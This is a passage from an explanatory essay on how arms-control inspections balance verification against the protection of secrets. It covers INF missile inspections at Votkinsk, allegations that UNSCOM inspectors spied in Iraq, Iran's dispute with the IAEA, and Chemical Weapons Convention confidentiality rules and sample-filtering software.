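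The most elaborate rules applied to neutron detectors. The Americans used these at missile bases, not at the Votkinsk gate, again to check that an SS-25 canister did not contain an SS-20. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 one, so the neutrons coming through the canister differed in number and pattern. The United States first had to bring in three detectors. The Soviet side chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before saying whether it would allow such devices. It could partly dismantle the other two while the Americans watched, provided it did not damage them. The Americans could then test that the detectors still worked.

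The memorandum gives no reason for letting the host choose from three detectors, but the arrangement would have made it risky to hide a spying device in one of them. If the Americans had doctored one detector, the Soviets would have had a one-in-three chance of buying it and taking it apart. If they had doctored all three, the Soviets would certainly have bought a doctored one. Specialists now use the word *certification* for the host's assurance that equipment is safe and leaks no secrets, which the purchase helped provide. They use *authentication* for the inspector's assurance that the equipment is genuine and gives true readings, which the American test afterwards helped provide.

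The two sides took reference measurements to establish what readings an SS-25 should give. The Soviets presented nine SS-20 canisters and nine SS-25 canisters, and the Americans chose two of each. Soviet staff took the readings while the Americans watched, then opened one canister of each type to prove what it held. At a base, the inspectors compared a canister with the SS-25 reference at up to 14 points. If every reading was within 50 per cent of the reference, the missile counted as an SS-25. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors also chose one canister to be opened regardless of its readings, which made the process partly random, according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

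### Three objections

CargoScan was late, and in June 1989 it still needed a building, safety tests and Soviet approval of both the equipment and the operating procedures, according to the official history on FAS. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready. They were under pressure at home, where Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were citing the delay to argue that nobody could verify such agreements. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at Votkinsk, describes this in his newspaper article *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015). He writes that in February the Americans announced that every departing missile now had to go through the machine.

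In late February Soviet officials raised concerns about magnetic tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety, according to the official history on FAS. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered them point by point, citing the treaty and the memorandum, but the Soviets were not satisfied. Lifflander adds that they worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design.

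Neither account explains the objection to tape. The memorandum required the inspectors to store images permanently at the gate but did not specify how. A tape is easy to copy and carry, and analysts in the United States could have enhanced a digital image in ways that would not work on a signed paper print. If that was the concern, it was sensible, because the memorandum limited the area that could be X-rayed but did not control copies of the permitted image.

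The Soviets seem to have had a good case on joint procedures. The memorandum gave the two sides three months after installation to test two kinds of radiation detector for monitoring the edges of the scanned area. It also left them to agree, after installation, on how to judge whether the machine was working properly. Since the X-ray source arrived only in January, the three months were probably not over by 1 March. Peterson could cite a signed agreement that allowed scanning, but some of its safeguards may not have been ready.

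The worry about the fuel looks weaker. In ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history from American diplomats, one speaker says that a machine able to see through the missile's skin "would have to cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". CargoScan was powerful, with some of its X-rays reaching 9 million electronvolts, but its beam was less than two centimetres wide, and any one point on the railcar passed through it in about a tenth of a second. At the maximum output given in the memorandum, the near wall would have received roughly 0.13 rads per scan, a fraction of the dose to a patient's organs in a typical abdominal CT scan. If the railcar had got stuck with the beam on, the wall would have received more than a rad every second, so Soviet officials had reason to want tests of the controls that would prevent this.

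### Nine days in March

On 1 March the Soviets announced that a railcar carrying a missile was leaving the plant. The Americans measured it, confirmed that it held a missile and asked to scan it. The Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that CargoScan was operational. Lifflander writes that the White House asked the Kremlin for a time-out. The two sides moved the railcar into an inspection building inside the American compound, where it stayed for more than a week.

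The official history on FAS describes this as constant American observation. Lifflander remembers a joint watch, during which the Soviet guards put their weapons on the floor and both sides threw a foam football around. He wanted to correct a report by two Washington Post columnists that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians. He writes that the two soldiers with the railcar carried rifles and never pointed them at anyone.

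Lifflander also reports that the Soviet Defence Ministry, the factory's customer, had threatened to fine it for late deliveries. The factory calculated that it already owed the equivalent of $27,000, and its staff asked the Americans, only half-jokingly, to help pay. The fines gave the managers a reason other than secrecy to get the missile out quickly, but they do not explain why Soviet officials refused a scan that would have taken less than a minute.

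On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said that the railcar would leave immediately and that others would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviets were denying the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. By torchlight the inspectors saw a missile with three stages, like the SS-25, rather than two, like the SS-20. The railcar then left. Two more missile railcars left the same day after manual inspection, also without X-rays and over American objections.

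Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, his Soviet counterpart. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, led by George Look from the Pentagon and Lev Kokurin from the Soviet defence industry. After five days the experts agreed on what the official history calls technical and operational steps to meet the Soviet concerns. By the end of March, CargoScan was scanning missiles under the new procedures.

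Lifflander does not describe the changes, and the official history says only that they left CargoScan able to do what the memorandum allowed. An American presidential report of March 1993, excerpted by Hafemeister (2005) in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, says that the United States modified its procedures so that the Soviets would accept them. The Soviets apparently won some changes to how the Americans used the machine, but it is unclear whether these concerned the tapes, the safety rules or something else.

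### Ambiguity or violation

Both detailed accounts are American, so we know the Soviet motives only at second hand. Still, the episode does not look much like an attempt to hide an SS-20. The Soviets opened the canister they had held back from the scanner, the missile inside appeared to be an SS-25, and they accepted scanning within weeks, once the procedures had changed. Their willingness to show the outside of the missile also suggests that they worried more about X-rays of the inside, or about the machine and its records, although the treaty required them to open the canister anyway. The evidence is weaker for the two other missiles that left on 9 March, because the official history does not record anyone opening their canisters.

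American officials were inconsistent about how serious the incident was. According to Lifflander, the United States declared it an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, but the 1993 report to Congress listed the refusal as one of six violations of the INF Treaty. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought none of the six was militarily significant and attributed them mostly to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements about procedure. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 654 SS-20s, so a few hidden in SS-25 canisters would have made little difference to the military balance.

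Hafemeister also thought that such procedural trouble was the reason START grew to 280 pages.

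## Charges that inspectors spied: Iraq in the 1990s and Iran in 2025

Khrushchev had predicted that inspectors would spy. In January 1999, American officials confirmed that UN weapons inspectors had helped record the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security forces, and that the United States had kept part of what it learned.

The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, which the UN Security Council created in 1991 after a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Under the ceasefire terms, Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. Disarming was a key condition for lifting economic sanctions, according to Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, took the lead on Iraq's nuclear programme, and UNSCOM handled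 the rest.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time. Unlike the Soviet Union, Iraq had not negotiated how much inspectors could see, so nothing limited inspections to what was safe for Saddam Hussein's government. The government therefore had reason to obstruct them even where it had no weapons to hide.

### Borrowed experts and shared guards

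UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom national governments lent and paid, according to the UN Security Council's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000). Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997, explained in an interview for Frontline's *spying on saddam* that this was because people who understand weapons tend to work for defence ministries, military laboratories and intelligence services. Some 40 or 50 countries helped in some way. The experts they sent signed an agreement not to pass information to unauthorised people while they worked for UNSCOM. Butler took it for granted that their governments, whether Russian, French or American, questioned them when they got home.

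No device could have stopped that leak, because the experts went home remembering what they had seen. Covering sensitive equipment would have limited what they saw, but inspectors searching for hidden weapons could hardly let Iraq choose what to cover.

UNSCOM also borrowed intelligence. Time reported in early 1999 that it had never had an intelligence section of its own. From 1992 the US Air Force lent it a U-2 and crew, and the United States gave it satellite photographs. It needed the help because Iraq was hiding things, including a biological weapons programme that Iraqi officials denied for four years before admitting that they had lied.

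In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a general and Saddam's son-in-law, fled to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also protected Saddam, ran the concealment. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, according to Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. Anyone monitoring those frequencies for information about hidden weapons would therefore also learn about Saddam's security. The American chemical weapons debate of 1984 had raised a different worry, about unrelated secrets at the same site.

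Saddam had good reason to worry about his safety. In June 1996 Iraqi counterintelligence broke up a CIA-backed coup plot, then used a captured CIA satellite device to tell the Americans that it had arrested their people. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen 1999) takes this story from a book by Andrew and Patrick Cockburn.

### The radio recordings

Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, came up with the idea of listening in. In 1995 he asked Israeli intelligence for portable commercial scanners and recorders. Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, approved the missions in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq in backpacks, mapped the frequencies, and recorded the traffic of the Special Republican Guard, the Special Security Organization and the office of Saddam's secretary, among others.

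UNSCOM then sent the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States, where specialists decoded and translated them. Some of the messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming, or told staff to hide material. The translations came back too late to help with the inspection they concerned, but UNSCOM learned a good deal from them about Iraqi methods.

By the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues feared for any inspector the Iraqis caught with a scanner. According to Time, the British were also tired of sifting thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. In March 1998 the United States took over. American agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and installed hidden automatic receivers. Vest and Madsen point out that press accounts disagreed about which agency sent the agents and how many there were. The receivers monitored only the frequencies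 that interested the US National Security Agency (NSA) and relayed the messages to its headquarters in Maryland. Israel had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA returned only partial ones, which only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see.

American officials attributed the takeover to the danger inspectors faced. Ritter, who lost his access to the material and resigned in August 1998, said that Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get control of the intelligence. He also told Vest and Madsen that an Australian specialist, sent to Baghdad that July to work on the collection, had warned him that the operation was far larger than anything UNSCOM was supposed to be doing. That story depends on Ritter's word, and Butler disputes other parts of his account. Butler told Frontline, for example, that a meeting with Secretary of State Madeleine Albright never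 took place, though Ritter's book bases an important argument on it.

The American government admitted the operation in stages. On 6 January 1999, after *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* had reported parts of it, officials described the intelligence they had received as a by-product of the inspectors' work (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). A State Department spokesman denied that the United States had worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". The denial concerned only motive and did not address what the Americans had collected or what they did with it. A day later, officials confirmed the radio operation in some detail. They said they had given UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest. The rest included material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government, though they said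 it had proved of little use for that.

Butler said that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. In the United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1999) of 6 January, Secretary-General Kofi Annan's spokesman said that Annan had "no evidence of any kind" that UNSCOM had spied. This is weak support for Butler's denial, because the spokesman also said that Annan did not supervise UNSCOM's operations and had no access to classified American intelligence.

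The United States admitted that it obtained Iraqi messages through UNSCOM and kept some that had nothing to do with disarmament, but that admission does not establish whether UNSCOM received everything it should have. UNSCOM could not check, and its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to look at raw material at NSA headquarters.

The NSA's arrangement was a kind of filter, since it took in secret messages and released selected parts to the inspectors. But the United States, one of Iraq's enemies, operated it and could read everything that went in. In principle, a machine under UN control could have kept the messages about weapons and erased the rest. However, it would have had to break Iraqi codes, which UNSCOM could not do without the governments that were helping it. It would also have had to recognise the relevant messages, which was harder because the Iraqis,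 who may have suspected that someone was listening, used code words for people and equipment.

### Antennas in the camera equipment

UNSCOM also watched Iraqi sites through remote cameras. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) reports that there were 30 cameras and that the system dated from 1995. In 1996, technicians lent by the United States installed equipment to send the pictures to UNSCOM's headquarters in Baghdad.

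On 2 March 1999 the *Post* reported that these technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, distinguishes the antennas from the radio recordings. UNSCOM had asked for help with the recordings and its chairman knew about them, but according to the *Post*, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas. The recordings targeted the bodies that hid weapons, whereas the antennas collected ordinary army communications, which were outside UNSCOM's mandate.

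The evidence for this second operation is weaker. The *Post* relied on documents and unnamed American officials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman, David Leavy, replied that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether information had been kept from UNSCOM. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation, which is consistent with the story, since the *Post* did not claim that anyone had told them. Butler told Frontline that he could not know whether others were "piggy-backing" on UNSCOM, and that if they were, it was wrong. The claim about hidden antennas therefore rests on a detailed press report that the American government declined to confirm or deny.

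Blurring or censoring the camera pictures would not have protected Iraq, because the antennas had nothing to do with the pictures. Finding them required examining the hardware. Soviet technicians could do this at Votkinsk, and designers of warhead information barriers would later have to allow for it. Iraq, however, had to accept whatever monitoring technology the inspectors considered relevant. UNSCOM was not well placed to find the antennas either, because it depended on the American technicians to install and run the system.

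### The bombing of December 1998

Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring at the end of October. In mid-December, after Butler reported that his teams could not do their work, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The first press reports about the recordings also made the more serious allegation that intelligence obtained through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose its targets. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* traces this claim to sources in Annan's office.

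The targets overlapped with the organisations UNSCOM had been studying. According to a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, bombs hit the Special Security Organization, the Republican Guard headquarters and the home of the man who ran both the concealment of weapons and Saddam's personal security. The White House (1999) listed the facilities of the organisations that concealed weapons among the targets. Officials conceded to Time that the recordings could have provided details on possible targets, but called the help "incremental" because the United States already had many other sources on Iraq. Butler strongly doubted the claim because he thought the Pentagon would not depend on any single source for something so serious.

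The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone attacking either Iraq's weapons or its government would have wanted to hit the Special Security Organization, and the United States had other ways to find a large headquarters. The recordings would have been more useful for learning where particular people were and how they moved. They may well have helped a little, but none of this evidence connects a particular bomb to a particular message.

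Leavy also said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM was used in efforts to change the Iraqi regime. The earlier statement that the retained material had been of little value in the campaign against Saddam's government casts some doubt on this, since somebody must have considered the material for that purpose to say so.

### The American defence

American officials argued that the Security Council had asked all states to assist UNSCOM, including with intelligence. Annan's spokesman gave the same answer when a reporter asked about Ritter's meetings with Israeli and American agents. A White House aide told Time, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." Officials added that Iraq alone was to blame, because it used the same people to guard its illegal weapons and its president.

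This is a fairly good defence of the recordings of 1996 and 1997. UNSCOM's chairman had approved them, and they were meant to find weapons that Iraq was obliged to declare. Ekeus also says that early in 1997 he warned members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

However, the request to help UNSCOM did not give the United States permission to keep material that UNSCOM could not use. American officials called the extra material a bonus, and one intelligence official asked Time whether they were supposed to put their fingers in their ears. Somebody had to read each message to decide whether it was relevant, but the United States could have destroyed the irrelevant ones afterwards. The defence became weaker after March 1998, when the NSA began to decide both what to record and what counted as relevant.

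If the *Post* was right about the antennas, UNSCOM did not know about that operation and got nothing from it, so the defence that it was assistance to UNSCOM does not apply.

### The UN's own inspectors

The inspections had already stopped when the spying reports appeared, but the reports made them harder to restart. IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) described the inspectors' credibility as battered and Iraq's position as harder than before the scandal and the air strikes.

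In January 1999 the Security Council set up a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, to find a way to restore inspections. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was not hostile to the inspectors. The panel's report, which Amorim (1999) sent to the Council in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, credited UNSCOM with accounting for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, and with supervising or certifying the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The panel wanted future monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive.

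The panel also wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever possible and to rely less on experts supplied free by governments. It recommended that intelligence agencies give information to the inspectors but receive none in return. It also asked for specifications for all monitoring equipment, including power units, and for independent purchasing of new technology. An inspectorate that bought its own equipment and knew what should be in it would have had a better chance of finding a hidden antenna.

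In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's plan of April 2000 adopted most of the panel's advice. Most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Extra experts on inspection teams would have UN contracts. UNMOVIC could still use experts supplied free by governments, but only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval.

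All intelligence from governments had to enter through the chairman or a single office. The head of that office could share sensitive material only with the chairman and people the chairman named. The flow of intelligence had to be "one-way only". The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* presents the one-way rule as a response to the allegations of 1999.

The new rules made inspectors less dependent on their home governments, but some information could still get out. UNMOVIC was allowed to tell intelligence agencies what would particularly interest it, and an agency asked about a certain bunker could infer that the inspectors suspected something there. An expert on a UN contract might still return to a national weapons laboratory when the contract ended. UNMOVIC would install and maintain its own equipment, but governments could still help it get that equipment.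 The one-way rule probably also gave governments less reason to share their best intelligence, since they got nothing back.

### Iran and the IAEA

In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war. Iranian officials accused the IAEA, which had inspected those sites for years, of passing inspectors' information to Israel, and Iranian media alleged that this included the names of nuclear scientists. The officials also accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of giving Israel a pretext for the attack with a critical report on Iran's nuclear programme. Grossi replied that nobody could believe an agency report had caused the war, and that the report's contents were not new. His reply did not address the accusation that the agency had passed information to Israel.

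Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the law took effect on 2 July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but the agreement collapsed before the end of the year.

Iran has still not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Before the war it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade and, according to Grossi, enough for as many as ten bombs. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to verify what has happened to this uranium since, and that the agency's board demanded information and access in June 2026. Twenty-one of the board's 35 members voted for the demand, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. The United States had launched air strikes on Iran early that day. *IAEA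 board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

Iran has given several reasons for its refusal. In August 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that inspectors could not visit damaged sites until a protocol for wartime conditions was approved, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reported that in September Iran called normal inspections under continuous attack "materially impracticable". In early November Eslami returned to the charge of spying, accusing Grossi of sharing confidential or sensitive information with Iran's enemies and calling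 him an element of the enemy, according to Haberler's *İran Atom Enerjisi Kurumu Başkanı, Grossi'yi düşmanla gizli bilgi paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported that Iran was still rejecting the agency's demands at the end of the month.

Iran's charge that the agency passed secrets to Israel is unproved. American officials admitted much of what Iraq had alleged, but Iran has no such admission to support its charge. The bombing of Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan is not evidence of a leak, because the locations of these plants had been public for years. Israel may also have had sources inside the Iranian government. Israel National News reported that Iran's foreign minister said in July 2026 that a suspected leak to Israeli intelligence probably still existed inside the government (*Iran FM admits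 suspected Israeli intelligence leak inside regime likely still exists*, 2026).

A state that had decided to build a nuclear weapon would also want to keep inspectors away from the missing uranium. The agency could test whether Iran's objection is sincere by taking up Eslami's demand and proposing a wartime protocol that limits who learns the time and place of each visit and what inspectors record about bomb damage.

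Iran has reason to fear inspection even if nobody at the IAEA has ever passed on a secret. Inspectors who visited the bombed sites would see what the bombs had failed to destroy, and an air force planning another attack would want to know that. Inspectors must also learn where the uranium is in order to verify it. If Iran has moved it, an enemy could find it by reading the agency's files or following its cars. A measuring device could confirm the amount of uranium in a container without revealing anything else about the contents, but the inspectors would still have to travel to it.

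## How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects industrial secrets

Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and chemical companies now use it in large quantities to make plastics. A ban on chemical weapons that covered only arsenals would leave out the factories that could supply them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, therefore opens ordinary chemical plants to inspectors, although nearly all of them have nothing to do with weapons. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

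Most of the secrets at these plants belong to companies. *Confidential business information* means trade secrets and other commercial data whose disclosure would harm a company, such as a recipe or a list of customers. The state is still the host and has to show that it is complying with the treaty, but the company bears the loss if something leaks.

### Which plants inspectors visit

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons themselves and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have large ones. The treaty also covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because the same equipment could often make a listed one. The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms that the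 government has since updated, gives these limits:

| Type of plant | Yearly amount above which inspectors may come | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

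In the last group, inspectors concentrate on plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements, but so do many pesticides and medicines.

The OPCW picks these plants partly at random, and the treaty limits how many visits a country must accept. The treaty text, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, sets the yearly maximum for the last two groups together at three inspections plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, up to a limit of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year. The maximum stays at 20 from 340 sites upwards, so plants in a country with 1,000 sites would be inspected on average at most once every 50 years.

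The declarations that companies file through their governments also reveal fairly little. A plant in the last group reports its output only as under 1,000 tonnes, between 1,000 and 10,000, or above 10,000. Schedule 2 plants must give the OPCW actual quantities, but the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* excludes these quantities and the plant's capacity from the details that other governments can request.

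### Why the chemical industry helped to write the rules

Chemical companies had good reason to take part in the negotiations. Governments were likely to agree on inspections of private plants whether or not the companies took part, and the companies knew best what a visitor could learn from a waste pipe or a control panel. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, advised the negotiators and later lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. American firms would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out, because the treaty has barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since 2000.

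IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, warned in a paper written during the negotiations that a general need-to-know rule would probably be ineffective without specific procedures. In 1993 OTA, which advised the US Congress on technology, called the trade-off between verification and protecting trade secrets unavoidable, but thought companies could reduce the danger by preparing in advance.

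### The Confidentiality Annex

The negotiators put the general rules into a separate annex, and those who later drafted a protocol on biological weapons borrowed from it. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to ask for only the minimum information it needs. A state can make anything it supplies confidential by designating it so. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) list four possible markings for inspection reports: Unclassified, Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The level depends on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give whoever obtained the information, according to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008).

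Inside the OPCW, staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. Each job description states how much access the post needs. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance for confidential information about its territory. As far as practicable, staff must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it concerns.

Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after their employment ends, with no time limit. Inspectors may not pass what they learn to any state, including their own, or take notes on things they happen to see that are unrelated to the treaty. They are full-time OPCW staff, unlike the experts whom governments lent to UNSCOM, though some will later work for other employers.

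The host may keep photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one plant locked up at that plant for the next visit, instead of sending them to The Hague.

If a state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's Director-General must promptly investigate, and can discipline an employee responsible and, in serious cases, waive the employee's immunity so that a court can act. The OPCW is not liable, so a company whose formula leaked could not expect compensation from it. When a breach involves both a state and the OPCW, the case goes to a Confidentiality Commission appointed by the treaty's member states. The commission held its regular session in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

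### A routine inspection

The UK National Authority describes what happens when the OPCW chooses to inspect a British plant that uses a Schedule 2 chemical. The government telephones the company as soon as the OPCW gives notice, at least 48 hours before the inspectors reach the plant. Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. At the airport, a British technical adviser checks their equipment against a list that the OPCW has approved. This check is much like the Soviet examination of American cargo for Votkinsk, except that the equipment comes from an international body instead of a rival.

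The inspectors know little about the plant when they arrive, because the declaration does not describe its manufacturing processes. The company briefs them for up to three hours and gives them a room, which they lock and seal whenever they leave. British officials stay with them throughout the visit.

The inspectors then walk through the plant. The treaty allows them to look at the outside of the reaction vessels, the pipes running in and out, the controls and the waste areas. They commonly ask to see warehouses, laboratories and even first-aid rooms. Safety equipment can be a clue to weapons work, so inspectors would want an explanation for unusually elaborate air filters in a workshop or a stock of nerve-agent antidotes in a medical room. The inspectors may watch staff operate the machinery but do not operate it themselves.

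Much of the inspectors' work is reading accounts. At a Schedule 2 plant they examine three years of production records, invoices and delivery notes, and calculate whether any of the chemical is missing. Suppose the plant began a year with 5 tonnes, made 100, sold 80, turned 20 into other products and lost 2 as waste. It should have 3 tonnes left. If the storage tank contains only 1 tonne, the company has to account for the other 2. For this calculation, the inspectors have to see who bought the chemical and how much they bought, which a competitor would like to know.

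The company can protect secrets unrelated to the inspection through *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits. Staff may cover a machine, clear papers from an office or let the inspectors choose one of several filing cabinets to examine. The British guide advises companies to do this sparingly, because routinely hiding things arouses suspicion.

Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors draft a report containing only facts relevant to the treaty. The company and the government can point out errors and ask for changes to protect business secrets. They also agree on the report's classification. Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that they have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's full consent. The final report usually arrives within two weeks.

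Erasing the drives protects the company, but it also prevents analysts in The Hague from checking the original data if doubts arise later. To make up for this, inspectors can record an "uncertainty" if missing records or denied access kept them from reaching a conclusion, so a host that conceals too much cannot get a clean report. Such a finding is very rare, and it suggests to every other member that the country may be breaking the treaty.

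### Software that hides the rest of a sample

A chemical sample can reveal a company's trade secrets. The main instrument for analysing one first separates the mixture, so that its ingredients emerge at different times, and then breaks each ingredient into fragments and measures their masses. The pattern of masses, called a spectrum, can identify the ingredient, rather like a fingerprint. According to *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Gregg 2014), written by the head of the OPCW's laboratory, plant staff take the samples at industrial sites, and the purpose is to check for listed chemicals the company has not declared. But an analyst who sees the full results also sees the impurities and additives that help to make a product work.

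According to NIST, the American standards institute, the possible loss of business secrets was a critical issue for the United States and many other countries. The commission that prepared for the treaty asked for equipment that would record relevant chemicals and suppress everything else.

Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tried to build such a filter in the 1990s. McGuire and Martin's *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* describes a program that compared each ingredient with about 70 spectra of weapons-related compounds. Instead of the full chart, the analyst saw only the stretches of time in which something matched, then the matching spectrum and its name. In a soil sample exposed to the nerve agent VX, the program correctly identified VX and one of its breakdown products.

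It found nothing in a second sample, to which the experimenters had added three relevant compounds, although an ordinary analysis had identified all three. A large background spike had spoiled the match. An analyst who can see the whole chart can subtract such background signals. The experimenters found the compounds only after lowering the required match from 0.75 to 0.15, which they noted would not be possible in a real inspection.

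From 1995, NIST developed AMDIS, the program that the OPCW adopted. It separates overlapping signals automatically, so it depends less on an analyst's judgement. In one demonstration in *AMDIS*, Mallard, Stein and Toropov used it to find 341 components in cardamom oil, where they estimate typical software might have found 50. AMDIS then compares each component with a library and, in restricted mode, shows only the matches. The Livermore failure therefore seems to have come mainly from a fault in an early program that better software could largely correct.

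In this mode, AMDIS works as an information barrier. The instrument records the secret data and the software withholds it, whereas the X-ray machine at Votkinsk never recorded the middle of the missile. The company's secrets are therefore safe only if the software works as promised and someone erases the original data. The inspectors have reason to trust the answer because they bring an instrument that their own laboratory has maintained.

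The remaining weakness is the library. It holds data on about 5,000 compounds, but a single entry in Schedule 2 covers an unlimited number (Blum and Mamidanna, 2014, *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The OPCW's laboratory acknowledges that a plant could be making a listed chemical that is missing from the library, and that restricted mode may prevent chemists from working out what else a sample contains. With the full spectrum, they might at least notice an unfamiliar compound that looked like a nerve agent.

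The treaty also bans using any poison as a weapon, whether or not it appears in the schedules. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog that laboratories can also synthesise. Epibatidine is not in the schedules, so a search limited to listed chemicals would miss it. The instrument cannot detect ricin or saxitoxin, although both are in Schedule 1, so inspectors use separate test kits for those.

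False alarms are possible too, because some permitted chemicals have spectra similar to those of banned ones. A company could clear itself by letting the inspectors switch off restricted mode, and NIST says that missions involving chemical analysis carry a general library in case they need it. But this would reveal more about the company's product.

Few inspections involve sampling. The OPCW's laboratory puts the number of sampling missions at eight to ten a year, and most industrial inspections depend on records and what the inspectors can see.

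### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover declared plants, where a careful violator is unlikely to make weapons. The treaty therefore lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This right revived the American worry of 1984 that inspections would expose secret sites unrelated to chemical weapons.

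The negotiators adopted managed access to protect secrets during inspections. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows the host to cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, among other measures. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only one inspector to part of the site. But if it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object or room has nothing to do with the alleged violation. For example, it might lift a corner of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

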